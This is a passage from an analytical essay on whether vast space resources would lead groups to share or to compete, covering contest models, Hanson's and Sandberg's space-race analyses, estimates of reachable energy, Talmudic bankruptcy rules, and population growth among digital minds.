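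Forethought lists several differences that could support trades like this. Groups may want different kinds of resources, prefer different places, be more or less patient, or feel differently about risk. Most of these differences disappear between two parties whose values are linear and *undiscounted*, meaning that they care about good things equally whenever they happen. Such parties have no reason to prefer nearby galaxies for their own sake or to give up more to get resources early. They also value a half chance of two galaxies the same as one galaxy for certain, so neither needs insurance from the other.

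Agents with conflicting goals can still want different kinds of resources. Tomasik's paperclip maximiser needs planets, which contain the iron and carbon for making steel, while a rival that wants to run simulations of flourishing minds needs stars for energy. If each starts with half the planets and half the stars, and has no use for the kind the other needs, a swap doubles what each can make.

Otherwise they need a hybrid good, one that both views value highly. Forethought describes one person who wants a galaxy full of pleasure and another who wants a galaxy full of freedom. The first could allow more freedom without losing much pleasure, and the second could add pleasure without restricting freedom much. Even if both galaxies end up 99.999% as good as possible on both views, each person has only gone from one excellent galaxy to two.

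Two equal parties can at most double what they would get by peacefully using their own halves, because each half already provides 50% of the maximum. With an equal split, a hybrid good that uses all the land benefits both parties only if it scores above 50% on both views. A score of 60% on each would improve their positions by a fifth. A party that already holds 90% can gain at most 11%, so it has little reason to make an effort for a much weaker partner.

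This limit assumes that cooperation doesn't make the resources more productive. Ord describes two people who could get much more done by working together on one person's project and then the other's than by working alone. Forethought expects such benefits of scale to level off for very large civilisations, so that doubling the resources would roughly double the achievable value.

With more parties, the possible gain is larger but harder to reach. A hundred equal parties could in theory each gain a hundredfold, but Forethought points out that they would need a single good that was nearly ideal for all hundred value systems. If they pooled their resources on a good that scored only 5% of the ideal on every view, each party would still get five times as much value as from spending its own hundredth of the resources on its ideal. Forethought is more hopeful about moral public goods than about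 finding near-perfect hybrids.

Even the twofold gain may be impossible if each view strongly favors a very specific use of resources. On a linear view, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. Forethought suggests that this arrangement could be anything from a long-lasting planet to a short experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They think the best uses of resources are probably far better than nearly all others. Part of their evidence is a survey in which more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about designs that nobody has tried, but if the best uses are far better than the rest, an arrangement chosen to suit two such views would probably score badly on both.

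Whether values are linear is separate from how particular they are. Planters who want as many villages as possible, but think any happy village is about as good as any other, could put their villages under the Wardens' trees and lose very little. They could hardly compromise at all if they thought only one exact design was worth building.

Similar views may be the hardest to combine. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob could each worship in a way that protects Claudia's forests. But they agree that nobody can worship both gods at once, so they have less to offer each other. This suggests that a good bargain depends on whether one use of the same land can serve both aims, which having a lot in common does not guarantee.

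A hybrid good can also lead to a new dispute over shares. Tomasik supposes that staples could be designed to hold paperclips. The staple maximiser, which would otherwise expect a third of the resources, could then offer to include paperclips in return for more than a third. Both sides would benefit, but they would still have to negotiate how to divide the gain.

### The share held before trade

If trade adds little, a party with linear values ends up with roughly the share it had when bargaining began. Its starting share matters much less when the other parties are easy to satisfy. Forethought describes a small utilitarian minority that might obtain almost every galaxy beyond the Milky Way because the majority barely wants them. The minority would have to outbid anyone who wanted those galaxies as much as it did. *The value of moral diversity*, a later Forethought essay, concludes that a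 few highly motivated altruists no longer add much value once more than about 10% of the people with power want large amounts of resources for incompatible aims.

Forethought therefore asks what share of people with roughly linear preferences would be altruists. Its rough guess is that altruists of the relevant kind would be about ten times as common in this group as in the whole population, so if they were one in a thousand people overall, they would be about one in a hundred of the group. Its reasoning is that few people today have values on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. The altruists' share of the group would shrink if growing wealth gave many other people linear preferences too.

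Each party seems to have a reason to seek power before anyone negotiates, because its starting share matters. Forethought considers someone with a billionth of all global power, in a world where people's values never converge. If the future is on course to be a hundred-millionth as good, by this person's standards, as it would be under their sole control, increasing their power a hundredfold would raise that fraction to a millionth.

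They don't recommend this. They think that if many people's values would converge after careful reflection, the same person could do more good by making human survival or a good future slightly more likely. The Planters and the Wardens can't rely on this answer if they are sure they will never agree. If they also have nothing to trade, and the Planters increase their share of the land from half to three fifths before the talks begin, the Planters will get a fifth more of everything they want and the Wardens will get a fifth less.

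## The view that a larger prize rewards whoever seizes it first

To push their share of the land from half to three fifths before any talks, the Planters have to use some of their resources, and the Wardens have good reason to use some of theirs to stop them. Economists study such rivalries with models called *contests*, in which every rival uses up resources competing but only the winner gets the prize. A larger prize justifies more effort, so abundance could make the rivalry fiercer even though there is more to share.

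### What rivals spend on a prize

The standard model, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, works like a raffle. A rival who buys 30% of the tickets has a 30% chance of winning. Each rival keeps buying as long as another ticket adds more to its expected winnings than it costs. If *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, their total spending settles at

(*n* − 1)/*n* × *V*.

Two rivals together spend half of what the prize is worth, three spend two thirds and ten spend nine tenths. If the Planters and the Wardens competed for a thousand islands, each would spend the equivalent of 250 islands for an even chance of winning them all. Each could expect a net gain of 250 islands, whereas a peaceful split would have given each of them 500 without any spending.

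If the prize were a single island, each group would spend a quarter of it. A larger prize increases the total waste but not the wasted fraction, as *Success functions in large contests* (2024) notes of the classic model. In another model in the same paper, cost rises with the square of effort, and the wasted fraction grows in proportion to the prize. But steeper costs can also reduce waste. According to *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026), two rivals in a Tullock contest with quadratic costs waste a quarter of the prize instead of half.

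The result also depends on how strongly spending affects the chance of winning. If a rival's chance depends on the square of its spending, a small lead in spending matters more than in a raffle. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a formula in which rivals in such a contest together spend the whole value of the prize, even if there are only two of them. A small lead could matter even more in a race to a star, where a slightly faster ship might take everything.

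But no group can spend the 250 islands before it owns them. Suppose each group starts with half a unit of land, keeps whatever it doesn't spend, and gets a share of the new land proportional to its spending.

| New land | Each group spends | Each ends with | Each would have without a race | Loss from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 25% |
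| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 500 | 500.5 | 0.1% |

Once the new land reaches two units, both groups spend everything they have. More land can't make them spend more, so the loss shrinks as a fraction of the total. A race for the stars could use up everything people own today, and the loss would still be small compared with the winnings, as long as the racers can't spend the winnings on more racing.

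Diminishing returns don't make groups race less in the table. Groups with logarithmic values dislike gambles, and a grab is a gamble in Drexler's model, but in the table spending buys a guaranteed share. The spending that gets a group the most land therefore also gets it the most value, as long as it always values more land. This means groups with logarithmic values race exactly as hard as groups with linear values. Only a group that already has enough land would drop out.

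### Does moving first help?

In a Tullock contest between two equal rivals, moving first makes no difference. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) proves that with three or more equal rivals, earlier movers spend and earn more than later ones, because more opponents can see their spending and be discouraged by it.

People don't seem to behave this way. Nelson and Ryvkin (2024), in *Contests with sequential moves*, had 333 students play a raffle in groups of three for a prize of 240 points. When all three chose at once, they should have spent 160 points in total, but they spent about 255 on average, more than the prize. In another version, one player moved first and the other two saw that choice. The first mover should have spent 90 points and each of the others 45. First movers spent about 89, but the others spent about 71 each instead of backing down. When all three moved in turn, the last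 player spent the most.

The players were students competing for a few dollars, so the results may not apply to a war over oil or a contest for a galaxy. Still, they are a reason to doubt that a bold opening move will make rivals give up. If rivals don't give up, the first mover needs a physical advantage, such as reaching the land before them.

### Hanson's frontier

The table's reassuring last row assumes that groups can only use the resources they had at the start. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes a race in which competitors can also use what they win along the way. Colonists send out small ships, which Hanson calls seeds. A seed that reaches an unsettled star builds a colony there, and the colony uses the star's resources to launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an unsettled star, so it goes to whoever lands first. Hanson thinks such claims would be especially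 hard to enforce against ships travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

Suppose that each colony at the frontier founds two new ones on average. A colony could instead launch its seeds a little sooner, or send them a little farther, and accept that more of them will be lost. If its descendants still survive, they pull ahead and become the new frontier. Others can then overtake them in the same way. In Hanson's notation, *x* is the distance from one colony to the next, *T* is the time this step takes, and *G* is the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. The frontier settles on the strategy that maximises

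*x*/*T*, subject to *G* ≥ 1.

At this point each colony founds only one successor on average and puts everything it could have used for further growth into speed. This can happen even if nobody wants speed for its own sake, because colonists who stop to build good lives fall behind and leave the frontier to those who keep moving.

The process needs colonists with varied values, enough independence for them to act on those values, and many generations of settlement. In a later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson puts at least a 5% chance on the whole set of assumptions applying well to at least 5% of our descendants. One assumption is that no ship can reliably and quickly travel a million light-years in a single voyage, so colonists have to stop often along the way.

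The race could still be prevented while the economy around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, because richer and more advanced ships could overtake anyone who left early without permission. Rules to prevent a race would need to be in force before that growth slows and enough varied colonists are far away and moving fast, because threats and rewards from home can no longer influence the frontier effectively after that.

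Hanson doesn't estimate what fraction of the shared resources the race would destroy. The title *Burning the Cosmic Commons* suggests most of them, but some of the results suggest less. A region that the frontier passed long ago could contain large amounts of unused resources, because the few colonists left there would be hurrying to catch up and wouldn't start slow extraction projects. The model is better evidence about who would reach new stars first than about how much would be left afterwards.

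### Sandberg's race

Selection has less time to work if ships can reach distant galaxies directly. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) considers two groups of the same species that start at the same place and time and try to claim as much of the universe as possible. If each can see the other's plans, the richer group wins everything. It sends probes with the same mass and destinations as its rival's and uses its extra resources to make them faster.

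Sandberg assumes that both groups have fully developed technology and can turn matter into energy perfectly. If a group uses a fraction *f* of its resources to build probes and the rest to accelerate them, their speed is

*v* = *c*√(1 − *f*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. Say the Wardens put 27% of their resources into probes, which then travel at about 96.3% of the speed of light. If the Planters have twice the resources, they can match those probes with 13.5% of what they have and send them at about 99.1%. Over 100,000 light-years, roughly the width of our galaxy, the Planters arrive almost three thousand years earlier. In a raffle, having twice the resources would give them two thirds of the stars on average, but in this race it gives them every star.

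The Wardens could concentrate on a few targets and send faster probes there. If the Planters see this, they can do the same and still win, although they may have to leave some other targets until later. If they can't, they may lose a few stars. Secrecy therefore helps the weaker group, and Sandberg's result doesn't apply when plans are hidden.

The result also depends on settled stars being safe from attack. Sandberg argues that they would be, because the owners could destroy their resources before an invader took them, and the invader would then have spent resources on the trip and gained none. This would not deter an invader that wanted something other than resources, such as the owners' destruction.

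Launching first gives only a limited advantage, because a faster ship can leave later and overtake. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of one billionth of the speed of light makes up for a year's delay. Rational groups might therefore wait until their technology stops improving, and then the richer one would win. Sandberg thinks this may tempt the weaker group to launch early and in secret.

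A group can also overtake a richer rival by stopping to gather resources on the way. In one of Sandberg's examples, the first group has 80% of the solar system's resources and reaches a destination 200 light-years away in 240 years. The second group would take 361 years to get there directly, but if it first settles nearby stars and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. It has to gather resources for at least seven years to win, and after forty years the first group is too far ahead. The first group could have prevented this by settling the nearby stars itself.

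### From Earth to the Sun to the stars

If the richest group wins the race to the stars, the contest to become the richest may matter more than the race. A country, company or other group might first gain control of Earth's economy through advanced AI or machines that build copies of themselves. If nobody did, a group might later gain control of the Sun's energy with a *Dyson swarm*, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The race to the stars would decide who controlled the future only if several groups were still competing after that.

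Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines the first two stages. With ordinary exponential growth, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative sizes. After AI can do all kinds of work, an economy might be able to turn its output into more workers, so that its growth rate rises as it gets bigger. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

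where *Y*₀ is the economy's size at the start and *k* sets the pace. Suppose the Planters start with 60% of output and the Wardens with 40%, and they don't trade or copy each other's technology. By the time the Planters' economy has grown 25-fold, the Wardens' has not even tripled, and the Planters have 93% of the total. They have not attacked anyone or taken anything from the Wardens.

Trade weakens this result, because smaller countries can form a bloc that grows as one large economy. A country would then need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Copying weakens it further, because countries that are behind can adopt others' inventions. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

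People disagree about whether the second stage adds anything to this. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so there is far more room to grow in space. A country that was weak on Earth might use a small early investment in space to overtake a stronger one. If its solar collectors could build more collectors and doubled in number every year, a rival that started four years later would need sixteen times the initial investment to catch up. Collectors close to the Sun could also shade a rival's. But machines that could multiply in space could probably multiply on Earth too, and rivals with the same technology would have little reason to wait four years. On this view, a leader in space would usually be a country that was already growing faster at home.

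Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the solar system's resources or more than 90%. Space could make the country's lead permanent even if it got only 60%. A country that is far ahead because of better technology will eventually reach the limits of what technology can do, and others will then catch up. If it has claimed most of the solar system by then, they will match its technology but not its resources.

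A first mover might also try to stop others from leaving Earth by filling the surrounding orbits with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) concludes that this would be difficult. It estimates that a launch through low orbit currently has about a one in two million chance of a mission-ending collision. Even if debris made the trip 500,000 times more dangerous, about 78% of launches would succeed, and each success would cost roughly 28% more. Someone who deliberately released huge amounts of fine debris could do more harm, but shielding would help against it, and launching that much material quickly or secretly would be hard.

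An early lead that nobody can overturn might reduce waste. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies rivals who fight a series of battles for one prize. In a tug-of-war, which a rival wins by getting a certain number of victories ahead, whoever falls behind becomes discouraged and stops trying, so the leader can ease off too. The rivals never spend the full value of the prize, however long the contest is. They can spend almost all of it if the lead stays easy to reverse, for example if victory requires many wins in a row. A race that is effectively over by the time someone controls the Sun might therefore waste little and leave one owner, while an evenly matched race might keep several owners but waste much more.

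The prospect of a permanent lead can also make people fight before the race begins. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* shows that war can be worthwhile even when both sides know exactly what they face, because the winner gains a lasting advantage. Suppose the Planters and the Wardens must each use 5% of all resources in every period to maintain an armed peace, while a war would destroy half of the present resources but leave the winner unopposed for good. With linear values and even odds, each group should fight if the future is worth more than four times the present. With logarithmic values, neither would fight, because the loser ends up with nothing.

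Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996), in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, find that a long shared future can discourage cooperation, contrary to a common assumption. In their model, conflict becomes more wasteful when people care more about the future, when resources can grow faster and when the rivals start with more. These are close to the conditions under which Drexler expects sharing to become attractive. But Drexler treats the whole expansion as a single decision, while in their model success today makes success tomorrow more likely.

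### What caring about other things costs

Colonists who want good lives for their descendants could at first expand just as aggressively as those who care only about expansion, whom Hanson's frontier seems to favour. They could build those lives once there was nothing left to claim. Their ships would need a few extra instructions for that stage, but a probe that can build a whole industry already has to carry an enormous amount of information, so the extra weight would be tiny. If it slowed the ships by one part in a trillion, they would arrive about four days late after a journey of ten billion light-years. Bad luck with dust or a failed engine could easily matter more.

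The expansion of the universe also limits how long the race can last, since most galaxies are already out of reach. Slightly faster colonists therefore have little time to build a lead, though even a tiny difference in speed would decide an endless race. Computers can check copies of their instructions for errors, so the colonists' aims need not drift as they would through biological evolution.

This argument works better for some values than for others. The Planters can cut down an island's trees to build ships and put villages there afterwards, but the Wardens can't, because they want the forest left alone. Anyone who objects to how the expansion happens, and not just to the final result, has to accept slower ships or give up part of what they wanted. Colonists who plan to wait also need the self-control to keep racing for millions of years and then stop.

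Another reply is that, beyond some speed, going faster isn't worth the extra energy. The table shows the energy a ship needs at different speeds and how far behind a beam of light it would arrive after crossing 100,000 light-years.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Energy per kilogram (0.9 = 1) | Years behind light |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 11,111 |
| 0.99 | 4.7 | 1,010 |
| 0.999 | 17 | 100 |
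| 0.9999 | 54 | 10 |

Going from 99.9% to 99.99% of the speed of light takes more than three times as much energy and saves ninety years on a 100,000-year journey. For a group with no rivals, this would hardly be worth it, since most stars will still be there ninety years later. But if the first to arrive keeps the star, a lead of ninety years is as good as a lead of nine thousand, so a small lead is still valuable even though the falling returns to energy limit how far ahead anyone can get.

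Physical limits might stop the race for speed anyway. Sandberg calculates that at about 99.7% of the speed of light, gas between the stars would heat a one-metre cube-shaped probe to the melting point of iron. Thinner probes could go faster, and heavier ones could survive larger grains of dust, but there would still be a limit. High speed also seems to need few resources in total. If matter could be converted perfectly into energy, one solar system's worth of resources could send thousands of tonnes of probes towards every star in the reachable universe at about 96% of the speed of light.

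Once both groups reach the speed limit, the richer one can no longer win every star by going faster. It can still send more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets, and the race becomes much like Tullock's raffle. A group that sends a third of the probes might then get about a third of the contested stars instead of none, although Sandberg notes that the richer group could secure the safest targets and leave its rival with the risky ones. Both groups would also have a reason to keep sending more probes, so the speed limit alone would not cap the resources they put into the race.

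## How much can be reached, and what follows if it is little

The resources humanity could reach in space are enormous but finite, and astronomers can roughly estimate them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates them in watts, which measure the energy available each second. The table starts with the roughly 12 trillion watts humanity now controls, and adds the share each person would have if eight billion people split each total equally.

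| Source of energy | Power in watts | Equal share for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Human use today | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 1,500 watts, enough to run a hair dryer |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 25 million watts |
| The Sun's whole output | 4 × 10²⁶ | a quarter of the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ | about twelve Suns |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | an eighth of the Milky Way |

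The last row covers everything that a signal leaving Earth today at the speed of light could ever reach, a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light-years. The expansion of space is speeding up, so light that leaves now will never reach galaxies beyond that distance. Most galaxies in a long-exposure photograph such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it, according to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025). Fewer than 5% of the galaxies astronomers can see are still within reach.

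Ord puts about 20 billion galaxies and 10²¹ to 10²³ stars inside the sphere, many more than the 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars that Bostrom and colleagues cite. Different assumptions about travel speed could explain much of the gap. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, count 116 million galaxies within reach of probes launched at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80% and 4.1 billion at 99%. If each galaxy has about 250 billion stars, as the Milky Way does, those counts come to roughly 3 × 10¹⁹, 2 × 10²⁰ and 10²¹ stars. The lower estimate therefore fits fairly slow ships, while Ord's is an upper limit that no ship could quite reach. *A Map of the Universe* separately estimates that our radio signals will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars.

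Counting stars is only a rough guide to usable energy. Stars give off less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter spiralling into a black hole gives off 5.7%, so a civilisation that could use black holes might get far more energy than the table suggests. But about 98% of all matter is either dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies, and nobody knows how to use either.

### What could make the total smaller

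The volume that ships can reach grows with the cube of their speed. Ships at 10% of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth as much matter as light can. Below about 0.2%, they may not escape the Milky Way.

Coasting ships also lose speed relative to the galaxies they pass, because space expands during the trip. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes, launched at half the speed of light, get about 4 billion light-years from Earth. If they could keep up their speed, for example by stopping to refuel and launching again, they would get about 8 billion light-years and could reach roughly eight times as many galaxies.

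Delay would put only a small share of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Expansion carries away about three each year, or one part in five billion of the total. Ord calculates that waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of them and waiting a billion years would lose 20%. After about 150 billion years, humanity would have only the 55 galaxies of its own group left. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argues that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut the risk of never settling space by one percentage point. Any need to hurry would therefore come from rivals, not from the loss of galaxies.

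Settlers can reach many places from which nothing can ever return. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) calculates that a civilisation expanding at 26% of the speed of light would eventually have half of its territory too far away to signal home. If *v* is the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light, the part that can still signal home is

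1 / (1 + *v*)³.

Near the speed of light, owners could visit or hear from only about an eighth of the reachable resources. The other seven eighths are still a gain for people who value settlements wherever they are, but not for people who want to visit what they own or at least hear about it.

Other civilisations may also have claims. Bostrom notes that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that nobody else will have settled much of it first. Suppose one expanding civilisation arises for every million galaxies, and all their territories end up the same size. Humanity would then get a million galaxies instead of 20 billion, a loss of 99.995%. At 250 billion stars per galaxy, that would still leave about 30 million stars for each person now alive.

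There is some evidence that such civilisations are rare. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a civilisation that set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from any of 2.6 million galaxies, but none seems to have done so. This could also mean that intelligent life tends to destroy itself before it spreads, in which case humanity's prospects of reaching anything would be poor. The sky might also look empty while other civilisations were on their way because, as Ord points out, if they expanded at nearly the speed of light, they would arrive soon after the first light from their expansion.

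All these figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. Current measurements fit this assumption but do not rule out all alternatives. If the acceleration stopped, there might be no limit to how far ships could go. Ord doubts that this would give anyone unlimited resources, because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many other civilisations, however rare, and each would eventually run into neighbours on every side.

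The largest loss would come from never leaving Earth. Energy is unlikely to be the obstacle once a civilisation can collect most of the Sun's output. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about six hours of that output would launch probes to every reachable galaxy if each probe delivered a 30-gram self-replicating machine. With a 500-tonne machine, the launches could take up to 11,400 years of that output, which is still short compared with the age of a galaxy. They assume fully automated mining and construction, which nobody can yet do. War, extinction or a decision to stay at home seems more likely to keep humanity on Earth than a shortage of energy.

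People who stayed would still have a lot of room to grow. Just 1% of the sunlight reaching Earth would give eight billion people 250,000 watts each, more than 160 times what they use now. But collectors on Earth take up land or sea that someone may want for something else. The Wardens would lose forest to solar panels on Earth, but not to panels orbiting the Sun.

### Adding up what people need

For people with satiable values, the number of galaxies matters less than whether there are enough resources to nearly satisfy all of these people. To check, we can add up the amounts that would almost fully satisfy each satiable value system. If reachable resources exceed the total, everyone with satiable values can have nearly everything they want, and the rest can go to people with linear values. If resources fall short, someone with satiable values will get less than they need to be nearly satisfied,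 however the resources are divided.

Suppose three groups of settlers need 100, 200 and 300 islands. If they find 1,000 islands, all three groups can have what they need, with 400 left over. Finding 10,000 would make them no better off. If they find only 500, at least one group will have fewer than it needs.

We can do the same calculation for energy. If each of eight billion people needed a million watts, almost seven hundred times what they use now, together they would need 4% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Collecting that much would transform the planet, but it is only one part in fifty billion of the Sun's output. Access to the Sun's energy would therefore be enough for people with needs like these, and it makes no difference to them whether humanity can reach 10¹⁸ stars or 10²³. The difference matters a great deal to people with linear values, but a larger number gives them no better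 reason to share. Resolving the uncertainty about the number of stars, which spans a factor of a hundred thousand, would therefore do little to help us predict whether people will share.

The test assumes that the needs are compatible. If two groups both need the same island, a thousand other islands will not help them.

### Dividing too little

When resources fall short, the groups need a rule for dividing them. Economists call this a *claims problem* or a *bankruptcy problem*, because a court faces the same question when a bankrupt company can't pay all its creditors. O'Neill introduced the formal model in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (1980). Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne point out in *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) that all the usual rules give the same result when there is enough to meet every claim, so the choice of rule matters only when there is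 too little.

The Talmud, a collection of Jewish law, describes a man who dies owing 100, 200 and 300 to three creditors. It lists what each should get if his estate is worth 100, 200 or 300, but doesn't explain why. *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* (Schecter, 2012) describes how scholars argued about the numbers for some 1,500 years before the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler found a rule behind them in the 1980s. The table applies the rule to the three groups of settlers. The first three rows are the Talmud's own figures, and the others follow from the rule.

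| Islands available | Group that needs 100 | Group that needs 200 | Group that needs 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 200 | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| 300 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 400 | 50 | 125 | 225 |
| 500 | 66.7 | 166.7 | 266.7 |
| 600 | 100 | 200 | 300 |

The explanation comes from another passage in the Talmud, in which two people hold a garment and one claims all of it while the other claims half. The second person has conceded half to the first, so they split only the disputed half equally, and the first person gets three quarters. Aumann and Maschler proved that for any estate and any set of debts, exactly one division splits every pair of creditors' combined share in this way. With 200 islands, for instance, the two smaller groups get 125 between them. The group that needs only 100 has no claim to 25 of those, so they go to the other group. The two groups split the remaining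 100 equally and end up with 50 and 75.

When islands are very scarce, the groups get equal amounts, because even the smallest group could use everything there is. Once the smallest group has half of what it needs, it gets nothing more until the other groups' shortfalls have shrunk to match its own. When there is almost enough for everyone, all the groups fall short by the same amount, which is 33.3 islands each when there are 500. A fixed percentage could not reproduce this division, because the smallest group gets a third of the islands when there are 100, an eighth when there are 400, and a sixth when there are 600.

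Aumann and Maschler suggest a connection with a Talmudic saying that more than half is like the whole, and less than half is like nothing. A lender who expects to recover very little sees any repayment as a gain, while one who expects to recover nearly everything sees any shortfall as a loss. This resembles Drexler's view that people judge an outcome against what they already have or expect.

The analogy is limited because the creditors were all owed their money, while needing 300 islands doesn't by itself give a group a right to them. A division rule can't be used to determine which needs deserve to count or whether people are exaggerating theirs. A group with satiable values has no reason to ask for more than it needs when islands are plentiful, but when they are scarce, asking for more usually brings more. Zumer and colleagues describe an earlier result for cases where people can claim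 any amount up to a common limit without penalty. Under a broad class of rules, each person then gets an equal share or the limit, whichever is smaller, regardless of their real needs.

### One group that wants everything

A single group with linear values can bring back the shortage even when there are a thousand islands. The three groups still need 600 between them, but a fourth now claims all thousand, so claims total 1,600 and the groups again need a rule for dividing the islands. *Historical claims problems* (2025) describes four standard ones. The *proportional rule* gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. *Constrained equal awards* gives everyone the same amount, capped at their claim. *Constrained equal losses* makes everyone lose the same amount, also capped at their claim. The *Talmud rule* combines the last two.

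| Rule | Needs 100 | Needs 200 | Needs 300 | Claims all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 62.5 | 125 | 187.5 | 625 |
| Constrained equal awards | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 833.3 |
| Talmud | 50 | 100 | 150 | 700 |

Only constrained equal awards satisfies the three modest groups. Even with a million islands, the Talmud rule would give them half of what they need if the fourth group claimed every island. The proportional rule would give them 99.94% of what they need in that case. But if two groups each claimed every island, the proportional rule would give the modest groups no more than half of what they need, however many islands there were.

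Even enormous resources may leave modest aims unmet if the rule for dividing them lets large claims take what small ones need. *Historical claims problems* lists a property called *scale invariance*, which means that if every claim and the total are multiplied by the same number, so is everyone's award. If two groups have linear values, their claims grow as fast as the total, so growth can't ease the conflict between them under a rule with this property.

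Constrained equal awards best protects modest aims in this example, but anyone who can multiply claimants can abuse it. If the fourth group splits into ten smaller groups that each claim 100 islands, there are thirteen claimants and each gets 76.9. The ten together get 769 islands instead of 400, and even the group that needed only 100 gets less than it needs. The proportional rule removes this incentive, because splitting a claim leaves its total award unchanged. According to Zumer and colleagues, O'Neill proved that it is the only rule that is immune to both splitting and merging and also meets a few basic conditions of fairness and consistency.

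### When the claimants multiply

Splitting one group into ten on paper creates no new needs, and a court that noticed could ignore the split. Population growth is harder to deal with, because new people have needs of their own. If the population keeps growing, its total needs may eventually exceed any fixed amount of resources, which would make abundance temporary.

Suppose settlers spread out from Earth in every direction at a steady speed. Their territory grows with the cube of time, so after *t* years its yearly growth rate is

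3/*t*.

The territory's annual growth rate falls to 1% after 300 years, 0.1% after 3,000 years, and 0.0003% after a million years. A population that keeps growing by 1% a year will therefore grow faster than its territory after 300 years, and territory per person will start to fall. Faster ships give each person more territory when that decline begins, but they don't change the date.

At today's energy use per person, the whole reachable universe could support about 3 × 10³³ times the present population. Growth of 1% a year would produce that many people in about 7,800 years, before any ship could get a tenth of the way across the Milky Way. A population growing at that rate would outgrow the Sun's output in about 3,100 years. That is a long time for a treaty or a constitution to last, and people may well choose to have fewer children. Energy supply could also grow quickly at first. In Armstrong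 and Sandberg's model, machines that start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury take the planet apart in 31 years and build a swarm of collectors around the Sun.

Fast-copying digital minds could catch up with this growth much sooner. Suppose a million of them also qualified for the $40,000 a year that Bostrom and colleagues imagine for 7.6 billion people, and their number doubled every month. If everyone received an equal payment, it would fall to $20,000 after about thirteen months and to $40 after about twenty-three. A budget ten times as large would delay the fall to $40 by just over three months.

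Shulman and Bostrom call the claims of such a population "effectively insatiable", even if each mind wants very little. Wages would not protect humans, since competition could push pay down to what it costs to run a digital mind, which may be too little to feed a person. Basing payments on how much each recipient benefits would be even worse for humans than paying everyone equally, because the money that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year. If every mind also had a vote, the digital majority would control the payments and the laws of property.

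This is a serious objection to relying on abundance alone, but it assumes that everyone who comes into existence has an equal claim on a common fund and that nobody limits their number. Shulman and Bostrom question the second assumption by imagining that people could pour garden waste into a machine and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would probably limit how often people used it, because a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. Societies might require parents to put aside enough money for each child, or issue a fixed number of permits. People who copied themselves might have to share one vote among the copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be fair for humans with this ability, similar rules may be fair for digital minds.

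Another answer is to give shares to groups instead of individuals, as in the policy that reserves 0.01% of all resources for humans. If the Planters then doubled in number, each Planter would have half as much and the Wardens would lose nothing. But the Planters' children would be poor because of a choice their parents made.

Either answer needs someone to enforce it for as long as the copying could continue. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the rules, and ask whether it would be acceptable to design minds so that they consent. Distance would make enforcement harder, since a government on Earth could not send orders to colonists who had gone too far for a signal to catch them. A limit on numbers would also fail to limit total needs if each person's wants kept growing with their wealth.

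## Whether wants run out as wealth grows

Nobody has ever been rich enough to show whether a person with a star's resources would still want more. The evidence comes from people on ordinary incomes, a small number of very rich people, and experiments on what people would pay to save birds or forests. All of it involves far less wealth than the resources of space would bring, but it is the only direct evidence on whether Drexler is right to rely on diminishing returns.

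### What another dollar is worth

Economists describe diminishing returns with a number, the *elasticity of marginal utility*. Call it *k*. If someone's income is *y*, the value to them of one more dollar is proportional to

1/*y*ᵏ.

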